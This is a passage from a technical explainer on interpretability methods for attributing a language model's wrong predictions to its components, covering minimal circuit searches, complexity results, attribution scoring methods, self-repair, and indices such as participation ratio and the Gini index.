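Setting components to zero also removes their support for competing tokens, so Oskin checked whether the model would make the same prediction with no components kept at that position. It did so in 12 percent of cases, using little more than the code for the current word, and Oskin excluded these. In the remaining cases, eight components chosen at random never reproduced the prediction, and the eight with the largest direct contributions reproduced it 7 percent of the time.

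The effect of a set also depends on the text, so the typical set doesn't simply make the model produce one particular token. Oskin kept each set but changed the text to one where the intact model predicts a different token. The model produced the original token in 7 percent of cases. In 89 percent, it produced neither the original token nor the one that suited the new text.

One of Oskin's examples resembles toy C. After "When everything is going well then you just", the model predicts "have" with probability 0.33. A slightly different version of the search found 18 components that reproduce this prediction, but removing a single component from the intact model is enough to change it.

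The n + 1 rule requires the same opposition in both tests, so adding the two medians, 13 and 8, does not show that about 20 components together produce the failure. Removing 13 components leaves nearly all the opposition in place, whereas keeping only 8 deletes most of it. The medians also come from different selections of predictions.

The 8 components are also not enough to run a language model. Oskin ablated the other components at only one position and the model processed the rest of the text normally, so attention channels in the set could collect information that thousands of other components had computed at earlier words.

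### Running the search on errors

Oskin's search doesn't require the prediction to be right, so a researcher could run it on the first wrong token of an answer, ranking components by how much they add to the wrong-answer lead. The check with no components kept is more important here, because some errors may be defaults that the model produces from the current word alone. A tendency to write minus signs could be one of them. Such errors can't be attributed to any set of components at that position, and their number would be worth reporting.

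The researcher should also compare each error with a correct case that has a similar lead, searching there for a set of components that produces the right token. Oskin found that confident predictions depend on fewer components, and Li and colleagues found that their models were less certain when they made errors. Without similar leads, errors could look more distributed than correct answers just because the model was less sure of them.

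A second version of the search would give the other components the values they had in the correct run on the matched case, instead of setting them to zero. The kept components would still have their values from the failing run. If no components are kept, the model simply repeats the correct run, so an error cannot be the default output. The components that favour the right answer also stay active. This search finds a set of components whose different behaviour is enough to turn a correct answer into an error.

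The two versions can give very different results. Suppose a single head supplies the opposition in the earlier version of toy B in which only the opposition differs, at 2.8 in the failing case and 5.5 in the correct one. With zeros as the background and the head left in place, the smallest set that reproduces the failure is six pushers. With the correct run as the background, copying in the pushers' values changes nothing, and the smallest set is the head. The second result is usually more relevant for component blame because it identifies what went wrong, rather than what carries the wrong answer.

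The controls carry over from Oskin's experiments. Random sets of the same size should fail to reproduce the error. The researcher should also run the matched correct input with every component outside the error's set at zero. If the wrong token appears there too, the set produces that token whether or not the network is failing, so it doesn't explain this particular error.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

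Oskin's counts are upper bounds, because a better search might find smaller sets. A fast method that always finds the smallest set is unlikely to exist. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study multi-layer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a component. They show that deciding whether a network has a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces its output on one input is NP-complete. No known algorithm for NP-complete problems has a running time that stays manageable as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

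The same holds for finding a small set whose ablation changes the output, and for finding a small set of values to patch from one run into another. These problems are no easier in general for shallow networks. Allowing the set to exceed the smallest one by a fixed number of components doesn't make them easier either. The problem is harder still if the circuit has to work on all possible inputs instead of one.

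Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they look for the neurons that a behaviour depends on. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) proves that finding minimal sets of neurons whose deactivation eliminates a behaviour is PSPACE-hard, which is believed to be harder than NP-complete. The proof relies on model circuits that are themselves PSPACE-hard to simulate. Running a transformer once takes far less computation, so this stronger result doesn't carry over to transformers.

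All these results concern the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far suggest otherwise.

A weaker goal, which is easy to reach, is a circuit that works and contains at least one known component it can't work without. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. To find one, we can put all the components in a list and keep only those up to some point. Keeping all of them reproduces the output and keeping none doesn't, so there is a point where adding the next component makes the circuit work. Binary search finds that component in about 16 runs for 46,080 components. But the resulting circuit may include thousands of components that contribute nothing, so its size is a poor measure of how distributed the behaviour is.

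Oskin's pruning meets a higher standard, since removing any one component from the final set stops it from reproducing the failure. Even so, the set may not be the smallest possible. Hadad and colleagues give an example of a circuit with three components, two of which cancel each other out. Removing either of the two breaks the circuit, because the other is no longer cancelled, but removing both leaves a single component that works on its own. A search that tests one removal at a time would keep all three components, although one is enough.

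Hadad and colleagues also show how to compute a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. Their algorithm collects small blocking sets and finds the smallest set that contains at least one component from each. Every circuit must also contain a component from each blocking set, so no circuit can be smaller than the set the algorithm finds. If that set is itself a circuit, it is the smallest possible. With blocking sets of at most three components, this happened in some of their runs on image classifiers. For a failure, an upper and a lower bound would be much more informative than a single number from a search that may have missed a smaller circuit.

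### Different sets for the same computation

Even a perfect search could return different sets, because several can tie for smallest. B has 210 smallest reproducing sets. Oskin tested for this by restarting the search from randomly chosen components. The search succeeded on 85 percent of predictions, compared with 89 percent before, and the median set size was the same. The two sets found for a prediction had a Jaccard overlap of 0.31, meaning that 31 percent of the components in either set were in both. Two random sets would have an overlap of 0.0004. But in a fifth of cases, the two sets shared no components.

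This makes it risky to compare failures by listing their components. Bayat Makou and colleagues show how such a comparison can mislead, though on a task that models mostly get right. They had five Pythia models copy sequences of words drawn from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, or from a mixed sample. Three runs for each model and condition produced 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, which suggested that the models handle them by different mechanisms.

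The team then tested each circuit on the other bands. Connections found in only one band's circuit also helped with the other bands. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, meaning that several circuits can perform the task and small differences in the data affect which one the search selects.

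To check that their tests could detect real differences, the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. Ablation confirmed that the rules used different components. In these models, the circuits differed in what they could do as well as in their structure.

Likewise, if two errors have different reproducing sets, the researcher should test whether the set from one also reproduces the other before concluding that the errors have different causes. A failed swap is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a set found for a single input is so specific to that input. Oskin's sets rarely worked in a new text. The copying circuits worked across bands, but each came from about a thousand examples and included between 3 and 33 percent of all connections, so they could be much more general.

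*ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of networks based on the wiring of real nervous systems, rejects overlap with a single reference circuit as the main criterion of success, because a search can find a good set of components that shares little with the reference. Repeating the search and recording how often each component appears gives a fairer picture than any single result.

### How the replacement value changes the count

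So far, ablating one of toy B's pushers has meant setting its push to 0. Suppose the researcher instead replaces it with the pusher's average push across inputs, which is 0.2. Three kept pushers and seven averages then supply 2.9, which exceeds the opposing 2.8, so the smallest reproducing set shrinks from six to three. Each replacement lowers the lead by only 0.3, so the smallest fix set grows from five to eight.

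The two sizes still add up to 11. When the components push equally, the replacement value changes each size but not their sum, which is a good reason to report both. If the average push were 0.3, the ten averages alone would supply 3. The error would then occur even with no components kept, and no amount of ablation would fix it.

In real networks, the replacement value can also change how much opposition remains. The sets that Oskin identified by their contributions preserved far fewer predictions when the other components were replaced with averages than when they were replaced with zeros. Oskin also tried a more realistic background, which uses a fixed linear map to estimate each layer's usual output from its input. With this background, a simpler version of the search needed a median of 18 components, compared with 16 with zeros. The main search needed only 8 with zeros, though on a different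 sample of predictions, so the choice of search may matter more than the choice between these two backgrounds.

Circuit size was similarly stable in the image classifiers that Hadad and colleagues tested. For a network that recognises traffic signs, the average circuit had 32.6 filters when the filters outside it were replaced with zeros, 33.4 when they were replaced with averages, and 34.3 when the circuit had to withstand a whole range of replacement values. But only about 40 percent of the circuits found with zeros or averages could withstand that range. Two replacement values can therefore produce circuits of similar size even when most of those circuits would fail a stricter test.

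### Larger models

Published studies disagree about whether larger models need larger sets. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using four simple tasks such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. For each model, they ranked the connections by estimated importance and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance. Larger models tended to have larger circuits.

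Oskin ran the search for single predictions on twelve models trained by others, and found no such trend. These six cover the range of sizes:

| Model | Components whose removal changes the prediction | Components that reproduce it | Searches that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 12 | 6 | 131 of 150 |
| OPT, 125 million | 6 | 16 | 141 of 150 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 7 | 6 | 60 of 150 |
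| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 14 | 4 | 102 of 150 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 9 | 2 | 32 of 60 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 34 | 2 | 47 of 60 |

The two 7-billion-parameter models needed only two components to reproduce a typical prediction, but this count is subject to a selection effect. The search succeeded on barely half of Qwen2.5's predictions, and the rest may well depend on larger sets. Mistral also has the highest count in the removal column, so it looks the most concentrated when measured by reproduction but the most distributed when measured by removal.

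The studies also used different methods. Tigges and colleagues counted connections, required a circuit to work across a whole task, and replaced everything else with values from an altered input. Oskin counted neurons and attention channels, required only that one token remain the top prediction, and replaced everything else with zeros. A large model could easily need more connections to perform a task reliably and still have a pair of neurons that can produce a single token when everything else is set to zero.

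Parameter count may not be the right measure of model size. The copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found had about 3,500 connections in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, but only about 940 in the 1-billion-parameter one. The larger model has fewer layers and heads, so it has only an eighth as many possible connections. The comparison is rough because the team chose a separate pruning threshold for each model.

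Poor training can also make a model look concentrated. Three of the eight models that Oskin trained with the main architecture were much worse than the others. In the worst one, removing a single component changed the typical prediction.

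## Scoring each component's share of the failure

The size of a fix set or a reproducing set shows how many components matter, but not how much each one contributes. Attribution scores measure how much each component raises or lowers the wrong-answer lead. Researchers can use these scores to calculate what share of the failure the top few components account for.

Scores also depend less on the margin of the error. In toys B and C, every component pushes 0.5, so both have the same scores, even though fixing B takes five removals and fixing C takes one.

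Researchers mainly use four methods to compute the scores, and the methods can disagree completely about the same component.

### Direct logit attribution

Because the final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, the simplest method is to measure how far each output points towards the wrong answer:

score = output · (w_wrong − w_right) / ρ

Here w_wrong and w_right are the vectors in the final matrix that produce the two logits, and ρ is the number the network divides the stream by in its final rescaling. The dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results. One run of the network gives every score.

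Because the method leaves out indirect effects, the scores can differ between two versions of the same failure. Suppose each member of toy D's redundant pair pushes 2.5 while both are active, and 5 when the other is gone. Then each scores 2.5. If the pair instead activates a later neuron that fires fully when either member is active, that neuron scores 5 and the pair scores 0, although the lead is 2.2 in both versions.

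### Removing one component at a time

To include indirect effects, a researcher can score each component by how far the lead falls after ablating it alone, as in ranked removal. This takes one run per component for every input. If the components are individual neurons and attention channels, even a GPT-2-sized model needs 46,080 runs per input. Treating each token position separately requires many more. Chinchilla 70B, for example, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

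Removing one component at a time also misses redundancy. In D, both members of the pair score zero, like the other eight candidates, even though the pair causes the failure. If the push of 5 instead required both members, each would score 5, and their scores would total 10, twice what the pair supplies. A "percentage of the failure" calculated from such scores may be meaningless.

### Gradient approximations

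Gradient methods estimate the removal scores without removing anything. They use the slope of the lead, meaning how fast the lead changes as a component's output starts to change:

score ≈ (output − replacement value) · slope

A backward pass, the calculation that training uses to decide how to adjust the weights, gives the slopes for all components at once. If the replacement value is zero, a component's score is its output times its slope. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) scores millions of neurons this way in a single run. If the replacement values come from another input, the method takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass.

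The slope describes only the effect of small changes, but an ablation is usually a large change. Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which this difference hides an important component.

Estimating a component's share of the failure from a slope can miss the effect of an attention head. The head converts its attention scores for earlier tokens into weights that add up to 1. When almost all the weight is on one token, a small change in the scores barely changes the weights, so the slope is close to zero. Replacing the scores entirely could still move the head's attention to a different token and change the answer. Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the slope only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two extra runs.

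The gradient estimate can also fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component directly adds 5 to the lead but indirectly, through later layers, subtracts 4.5. Its true score is 0.5, but if the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 11 percent, the estimate is about zero. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the sizes of the estimates. Using sizes discards the sign, so a researcher studying a failure has to recover it by ablating the highest-ranked components.

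The errors in gradient estimates are often large. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared these estimates with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one head known to detect repeated words ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its gradient score.

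Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how later layers respond to the change. Their correction adds a term for curvature, which is how the slope changes on the way to the replacement value. They have to compute it separately for each component, so they apply it only to estimates that look unreliable. How much it helps depends on the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, a version that takes five small steps cut the error from 20 to 4 percent on a name-completion task, but only from 53 to 49 percent on a fact-recall task.

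Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a few components account for most of the error in attribution patching's estimates, and that on a single prompt many of the remaining errors have the same sign. Their method measures a sample of components exactly and shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same amount of computation to check only the largest estimates.

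Errors that share a sign are a particular problem for measuring spread. An error of 0.001 logits in each component's score is too small to affect the top of a ranking, but across 46,080 components it adds up to 46 logits, which could make a concentrated failure look widely distributed. Neither of these two papers studied failures as such, but the arithmetic is the same whether the model's answer is right or wrong.

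### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a failure, the method starts with all n candidates ablated and restores them one at a time. Each component gets credit for how much the lead rises when it returns. Because the credit depends on the order, the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

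The sum runs over all n! orders, P is the set of components restored before component i, and v(P) is the lead when only the components in P are restored.

In D, whichever member of the pair returns first raises the lead by 5, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 2.5. The other eight candidates get 0. The values add up to 5, which is the difference between the lead with all the candidates active, 2.2, and the lead with none, −2.8. Shapley values always add up to this difference, so shares calculated from them have a meaningful total.

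But a Shapley value does not show how components work together. Here are three ways in which a pair could supply a push of 5:

| How the pair works | Score of each when removed alone | Score of each when restored alone | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (toy D) | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Their pushes add up | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both are necessary | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

For a pair of components, the Shapley value is the average of the two scores before it. Reporting only the average hides the redundancy that makes D hard to fix, so it is better to report the removal scores too.

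Computing exact Shapley values requires the lead for every possible set of components. Ten candidates have 1,024 sets, but the 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small have about 10⁴⁷. Researchers therefore sample random orders of the components or divide the credit among only a few parts. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides a single attention head's importance among the three signals that determine which positions it attends to and what it copies from them. COAR's regression is a related shortcut, but its scores depend on the fraction of candidates ablated at a time. Raising that fraction from 5 to 50 percent would raise the score for each member of D's pair from 0.25 to 2.5.

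The meaning of a Shapley value also depends on what the players contribute to. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses Shapley values to measure how much each attention head helps a separate classifier predict whether the model is right. A head could score highly because it helps predict errors, without causing any of them.

### Positive and negative contributions

Most networks have components on both sides of an answer, so a share of the failure needs a choice of total. Oskin compares three versions of n90, the number of top-ranked components needed to reach 90 percent of the total:

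- The net version divides by the sum of all the scores, with negative scores cancelling positive ones.
- The positive version divides by the sum of the positive scores alone.
- The absolute version ignores signs and divides by the sum of the sizes.

Oskin applied all three to the same direct scores for 115 ordinary predictions. Toys B and C show the same effect on a small scale, if we count the opposition as a single eleventh component:

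| Total | Toy B | Toy C | Oskin's predictions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 4 | 1 | 53 |
| Positive | 9 | 9 | 11,974 |
| Absolute | 10 | 10 | 23,971 |

The same predictions therefore rely on either 0.1 percent of the model's components or more than half of them, depending on the version of the score. In this model, the contributions against the predicted token typically add up to 20 times the net total, so most of what the positive and absolute versions count cancels out.

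Oskin favors the net total, arguing that the opposing contributions are mostly background activity unrelated to the prediction. To test this, Oskin took pairs of positions in ordinary text that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. If the model had special components for ruling out the losing token, the push against that token should have stood out, but it did not. The total push against the losing token was 0.96 times the push for it, compared with 0.97 for another plausible token and 1.02 for a random one. It took 26 percent of the model's components to account for 90 percent of the push against the losing token, the same as when Oskin shuffled the signs at random. About three quarters of the contributions on both sides were constants that the components add at every position.

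Removing components supports the same conclusion. When Oskin removed the 64 components with the highest signed scores, the predicted token's logit fell by 5.5 times the average change in other tokens' logits. Removing the 64 with the largest absolute scores gave a ratio of only 3.2, partly because that list includes components that worked against the prediction.

This is good evidence that the absolute version overstates how many components an ordinary prediction depends on. It is weaker evidence about failures, where the opposition may be what went wrong. In Rai and colleagues' parentheses errors, leaving out the reliable components would give only half of the explanation. The sign errors in Qwen-2.5-72B are an even clearer case. Agarwal and colleagues found that two late layers push for a minus sign whichever sign the model writes. A layer between them pushes for a plus, most strongly when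 the model writes one. The model wrongly writes a minus when this middle layer fails to oppose the push for a minus. A list of the components that favour the wrong minus would therefore leave out the layer that failed and include the two that behaved as usual.

The net total has a further problem when the target is the wrong-answer lead. Oskin scored the logit of the predicted token, which was typically about 12, but the lead can be close to zero, and then a single component may exceed 90 percent of it. This is why the net count is 1 for toy C, even though ten equal components produce the error. The net count therefore depends on the margin, which the scores otherwise don't, and it is meaningless when the net total is zero or negative.

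A few large constants can distort the net count too. In one model that Oskin trained, four attention channels wrote large values at every position, and the net count was one or two components per prediction. After Oskin subtracted each component's constant part, the count rose to 94.

For failures, it is better to subtract each component's score in a matched correct case from its score in the failing case. In one version of toy B, a head opposes the error with a strength of 2.8 when the network fails and 5.5 when it succeeds. The ten pushers score 0.5 in both cases, so their difference is 0. The head's score changes from −5.5 to −2.8, a difference of 2.7, so the subtraction correctly identifies the head as the component that behaved differently. Constants and other background activity common to both cases also cancel.

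Positive and negative scores can also cancel when researchers average over inputs. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) scores one attention block on 357 reworded questions. The block's average score was 0.05 across all the rewordings but 1.18 across the 11 that made the model fail. Among the rewordings that the model still answered correctly, the block scored about 0.4 where the rewording had reduced the model's margin and about −0.4 where it had increased the margin, so the two groups nearly cancelled. Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, but the example shows why researchers should average failures separately.

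### Self-repair

Redundancy and self-repair can both make an important component look unimportant. Redundancy exists before the ablation, whereas self-repair is a change in the remaining components after it.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) scored each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model in two ways while the model recalled facts correctly. They measured the layer's direct contribution to the answer's logit, and how much that logit dropped when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution, although it should have been larger because ablation also disrupts any later layer that uses the missing output. The two scores were only weakly correlated except in the last layers.

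To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured every layer's direct score again after each ablation. When they ablated an important attention layer, another attention layer slightly later in the network often contributed more than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Some MLP layers had also been pushing the top answer down, and they pushed less once the ablation had weakened that answer. The developers had trained the model without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have taught it to cope with missing components.

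Layers also adjust to one another in normal operation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one wrote. The size of the correction depends on the strength of the previous layer's output. Removing a layer should therefore remove some of the correction that follows it, which would make the net loss smaller than the layer's direct score. The effect is strongest in the first two thirds of the network, so it probably matters less for direct scores in the last few layers.

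For individual predictions, Oskin measured how far the effect of removing several components together fell short of their direct scores. If the scores predicted this effect perfectly, the predicted token's logit would drop by the sum of the removed components' scores. The actual drop was 42 percent of that sum for the top 4 components, 50 percent for the top 16 and 47 percent for the top 64.

Oskin attributes the gap to self-repair, but some of it may come from the final rescaling. Removing components shrinks the residual stream, so the network divides it by a smaller number, which can raise all the logits together. In GPT-2, this effect was so large that removing components that supported a token appeared to raise its logit. Oskin therefore recommends measuring damage by the difference between the token's logit and its strongest rival's. The wrong-answer lead is also a difference between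 two logits, so it has the same advantage.

Self-repair changes how concentrated the scores look only if it compensates for some components proportionally more than others. If every component's removal score is half its direct score, the shares stay the same. But suppose one component has a direct score of 5 and ten others have 0.5 each. If the network compensates for 80 percent of the large component's effect and none of the others', the large component's removal score is 1 and the others stay at 0.5. The large component's share falls from a half to a sixth, and the failure looks much more distributed.

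Repairs can also alter the scores. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) compares scores for errors by code-writing models with the components that carry a calculated repair. The rank correlation was between 0.23 and 0.65. This doesn't prove the scores wrong, because the components in a repair need not be the cause of the error, as strengthening the opposition in toy B showed. But the scores changed once the repair was in place, so a researcher who plans several changes should recompute them after each one.

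### What to report with the scores

A component's share of the failure depends on the target quantity. In the earlier example, four components push 3, 1, 1 and 1 against an opposition of 3.5. If the target is the lead, the largest component has a Shapley value of 3, half of the total. If the target is whether the network fails at all, adding that component causes the failure in three quarters of the possible orders, so its share is 75 percent. The report should also specify whether the scores describe one input or an average, and which inputs the average covers.

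An n90 is hard to interpret without its total. Reporting the sums of the positive and negative scores separately lets readers see how much cancels and whether the net is too close to zero to divide by.

Removal scores, their gradient estimates and Shapley values all compare a component's output with a replacement value, and the score depends on which value is used. In toy B, each pusher's score is 0.5 when the replacement is zero, 0.3 when it is the average push of 0.2, and 0 when it is the value from the matched correct case. Direct logit attribution implicitly compares each output with zero, although it involves no ablation.

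Scoring a failure by neuron can show far more cancellation than scoring it by block. Suppose an MLP block has a direct score of 1, made up of neurons that contribute 6 in total and neurons that contribute −5 in total. Scoring the neurons separately leaves the net total unchanged but raises the block's contribution to the positive total from 1 to 6, and to the absolute total from 1 to 11.

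## Turning the scores into one number

Scoring every neuron in a network produces tens of thousands of numbers, and researchers usually want one figure for how concentrated the scores are. Economists, ecologists and engineers have faced the same problem and together have produced dozens of indices. Some of these differ by a factor of several hundred on the same list of attribution scores.

Most of the indices work with shares. If the scores s are non-negative, because the researcher has taken absolute values or kept only the positive ones, each component's share is

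p = s / Σs

and the shares add up to 1.

In this section's running example, one component adds 5 to the wrong answer's lead and 1,000 others add 0.01 each. The total is 15, so the large component contributes a third of it and each small one contributes 1/1,500. It isn't obvious whether this failure is concentrated. If the rest of the network reduces that lead by 12, removing the large component fixes the error. If it reduces the lead by only 8, removing the large component still leaves the wrong answer ahead by 2, and 201 of the small ones have to be removed as well.

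### Counting from the top of the list

The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares. In the example, the top component has 33 percent of the total, the top ten have 34 percent and the top hundred have 40 percent.

To compute n90, the researcher instead fixes the percentage at 90 and counts the components needed to reach it. With absolute scores, 90 percent of the total is 13.5. The large component supplies 5 and 850 small ones supply the remaining 8.5, so n90 is 851.

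The count depends heavily on the cut-off. Reaching 30 percent of the total takes one component, while reaching 50 percent takes 251. When a list has one large score and a long tail, n90 mostly measures the tail. If the large component scored 50 instead of 5, it would make up 83 percent of the total, but n90 would still be as high as 401.

### Effective numbers

Four other common indices are one formula with different settings:

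D = (Σ pᑫ)^(1/(1 − q))

The sum runs over the components with nonzero scores, and q is called the order. Ecologists use this formula to count the species in a habitat when some are common and others rare, and call the results Hill numbers, after Mark Hill. If k components have equal shares, the sum is k · (1/k)ᑫ, and D equals k for every order. For unequal shares, D is the number of equal components that would give the same D, so it is called an effective number.

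| Order q | What the formula becomes | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The number of nonzero scores | 1,001 |
| 1 | exp(−Σ p ln p), the exponential of Shannon entropy | 189 |
| 2 | 1/Σp² = (Σs)²/Σs², the participation ratio | 9.0 |
| Infinity | One over the largest share | 3 |

Orders 0 and 2 follow by substitution. At order 1 the exponent would divide by zero, so we take the limit as q approaches 1. The logarithm of D is ln(Σpᑫ)/(1 − q). Its numerator and denominator both approach zero, and the ratio of their slopes at q = 1 is the entropy, −Σ p ln p. As q grows very large, the largest share dominates the sum, and D approaches one divided by that share.

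The four indices are different averages of the same counts, weighted by share. A component's count is the number of components there would be if they all had its share. A component with a third of the total has a count of 3, and one with 1/1,500 has a count of 1,500. Order 0 is the ordinary average (⅓ × 3 + ⅔ × 1,500 = 1,001). Order 1 is the geometric average (3^⅓ × 1,500^⅔ = 189). Order 2 is the harmonic average, which depends heavily on the small counts and so on the large components. Order infinity is the smallest count. A higher order therefore never gives a larger number, and a big gap between the orders is a sign of a long tail.

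Squaring the scores first changes the answer again. In the example, the participation ratio of the squared scores is 25.1²/625, or about 1.0, so the thousand small components barely affect it. Squaring therefore changes the result from nine components to one. Scores are already squares when they are variances or squared lengths of a component's output, so a reported participation ratio is hard to interpret unless the researcher states whether the scores were squares.

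### The Gini index and Hoyer's measure

Two more indices run from 0 for equal scores to 1, or nearly 1, when one component has everything. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth, depends on ranks. With the shares sorted from smallest (k = 1) to largest (k = N), it is

Gini = 1 − 2 Σ p₍ₖ₎ · (N − k + ½)/N

The weight falls steadily from almost 1 for the smallest score to almost 0 for the largest, so the index is low when the low-ranked components hold much of the total. When one score is large and the rest are small and equal, the index equals the largest share minus 1/N, which in the example is 1/3 − 1/1,001, or 0.33.

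Hoyer's measure compares the sum of the scores with the square root of the sum of their squares:

Hoyer = (√N − Σs/√Σs²) / (√N − 1)

The fraction in the middle is the square root of the participation ratio, so Hoyer's measure is a participation ratio rescaled by the number of components. In the example, the measure is (31.6 − 3.0)/30.6, or 0.93.

These scores look fairly even by the Gini index but highly concentrated by Hoyer's measure. Both calculations are correct. A participation ratio of 9 is small compared with 1,001, but the thousand low-ranked components hold two thirds of the total.

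Both indices also depend on how many components are on the list. The right-hand column below shows the values for the same failure in a network of 46,080 components, where the additional components all score zero.

| Index | 1,001 components | 46,080 components |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 33% | 33% |
| n90 | 851 | 851 |
| Exponential of entropy | 189 | 189 |
| Participation ratio | 9.0 | 9.0 |
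| Gini index | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Hoyer's measure | 0.93 | 0.99 |

### Six criteria for a good index

One way to choose between indices is to decide in advance how a good one should behave. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) did this for signal processing, where a signal is sparse if a few of its coefficients contain most of its energy. They took four criteria from the economics of inequality, added two more, and tested fifteen measures against all six. The last three columns show which criteria each index meets.

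| Criterion | Change to the scores | What concentration should do | Participation ratio | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move some of a larger score to a smaller one | Fall | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scaling | Multiply every score by the same factor | Stay the same | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rising Tide | Add the same amount to every score | Fall | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloning | Add an identical copy of the whole list | Stay the same | No | No | Yes |
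| Bill Gates | Make one score larger and larger | Rise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Babies | Add scores of zero | Rise | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the Gini index met all six, and Hurley and Rickard recommend it for that reason. Hoyer's measure came second.

The participation ratio is not one of their fifteen measures, but one over its square root is. They mark that quantity as failing Rising Tide, which is an algebra error. Adding the same amount to every score always moves the shares closer together. In their test case, with scores of 1, 3 and 5, adding 0.5 to each raises the participation ratio from 2.31 to 2.46, as the criterion requires. Their results for Hoyer's measure also support this, since it passes and is just a rescaled participation ratio when the number of scores is fixed.

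The simpler criteria help catch mistakes. One of the fifteen measures, a form of kurtosis, is one over the participation ratio of the squared scores, and it fails the Robin Hood criterion. If three components score 2, 1 and 0.3, moving 0.01 from the second to the third should lower the measured concentration, but it raises it slightly.

A measure can easily be made to depend on the overall scale of the scores by accident. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured how sharply certain directions inside a language model favour particular tokens by computing entropy after a softmax, which exponentiates the scores before dividing by the total. A softmax would give the large component in the example 13 percent of the total. If every score doubled, that component would get 96 percent, although the relative contributions would be the same. A softmax suits logits,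 which the model exponentiates anyway, but it is a poor way to turn attribution scores into shares.

### Why cloning is doubtful for blame

The six criteria overlap. Hurley and Rickard prove that a measure that satisfies Robin Hood and Scaling must also satisfy Bill Gates, and that if it satisfies Cloning too, it must satisfy Babies. The participation ratio satisfies Robin Hood and Scaling, so if it satisfied Cloning it would satisfy all six. The Gini index's advantage over it therefore depends on whether Cloning is a good criterion.

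Hurley and Rickard themselves call the requirement that duplicating the list leave its sparsity unchanged "somewhat controversial". They argue that as we draw more coefficients from the same distribution, the measured sparsity should settle down, which it can't do if doubling the list changes the result.

For component blame, doubling the list changes how distributed the failure is. Toy A has ten candidates, one of which pushes 5 against an opposition of 2.8. Suppose every candidate gets an identical twin and the opposition stays the same. Two components now push 5 each and eighteen push nothing. Removing one of the two no longer fixes the failure, because the other's push still exceeds the opposition, so the smallest fix set grows from one component to two. The participation ratio and the effective numbers of every other order also rise from 1 to 2, but the Gini index stays at 0.9.

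The Gini index is questionable because it depends on how many components are counted as candidates. Toy B has ten components that contribute equally to the failure, so its Gini index is 0 if they are the only candidates. If the candidates are all 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, and the others score zero, it is 0.94. With 46,080 candidates, it is 0.9998, although a researcher would have to repair the same ten components in each case. In a large network, almost any failure will have a Gini index close to 1 if most components contribute nothing.

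The Gini index instead measures what fraction of the network is involved, which can be the right measure for comparing networks of different sizes. It is also more useful when a researcher can score only a random sample of the neurons, because the sample's Gini index estimates that of the whole network, whereas its participation ratio may be far too low. But the sample has to be random. Liu and Deng computed the Gini index on only the highest scores in each list, and doing that with the top ten scores in the worked example gives 0.88 instead of 0.33.

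### Small errors in many scores

Effective numbers don't change when a researcher adds components that score exactly zero. Measured scores are rarely exactly zero, though. Suppose that one component out of 46,080 causes a failure and scores 5, and that every other component has a true score of zero but a measurement error of 0.001. The results are:

- The participation ratio is 104.
- The exponential of entropy is about 22,000.
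- n90 is 40,973.
- The participation ratio of the squared scores is 1.0.

The correct answer is 1. Higher orders are less affected by this kind of error because they give less weight to small scores, which is the best argument for squaring. For the same reason, they would obscure a cause that really was spread over thousands of components.

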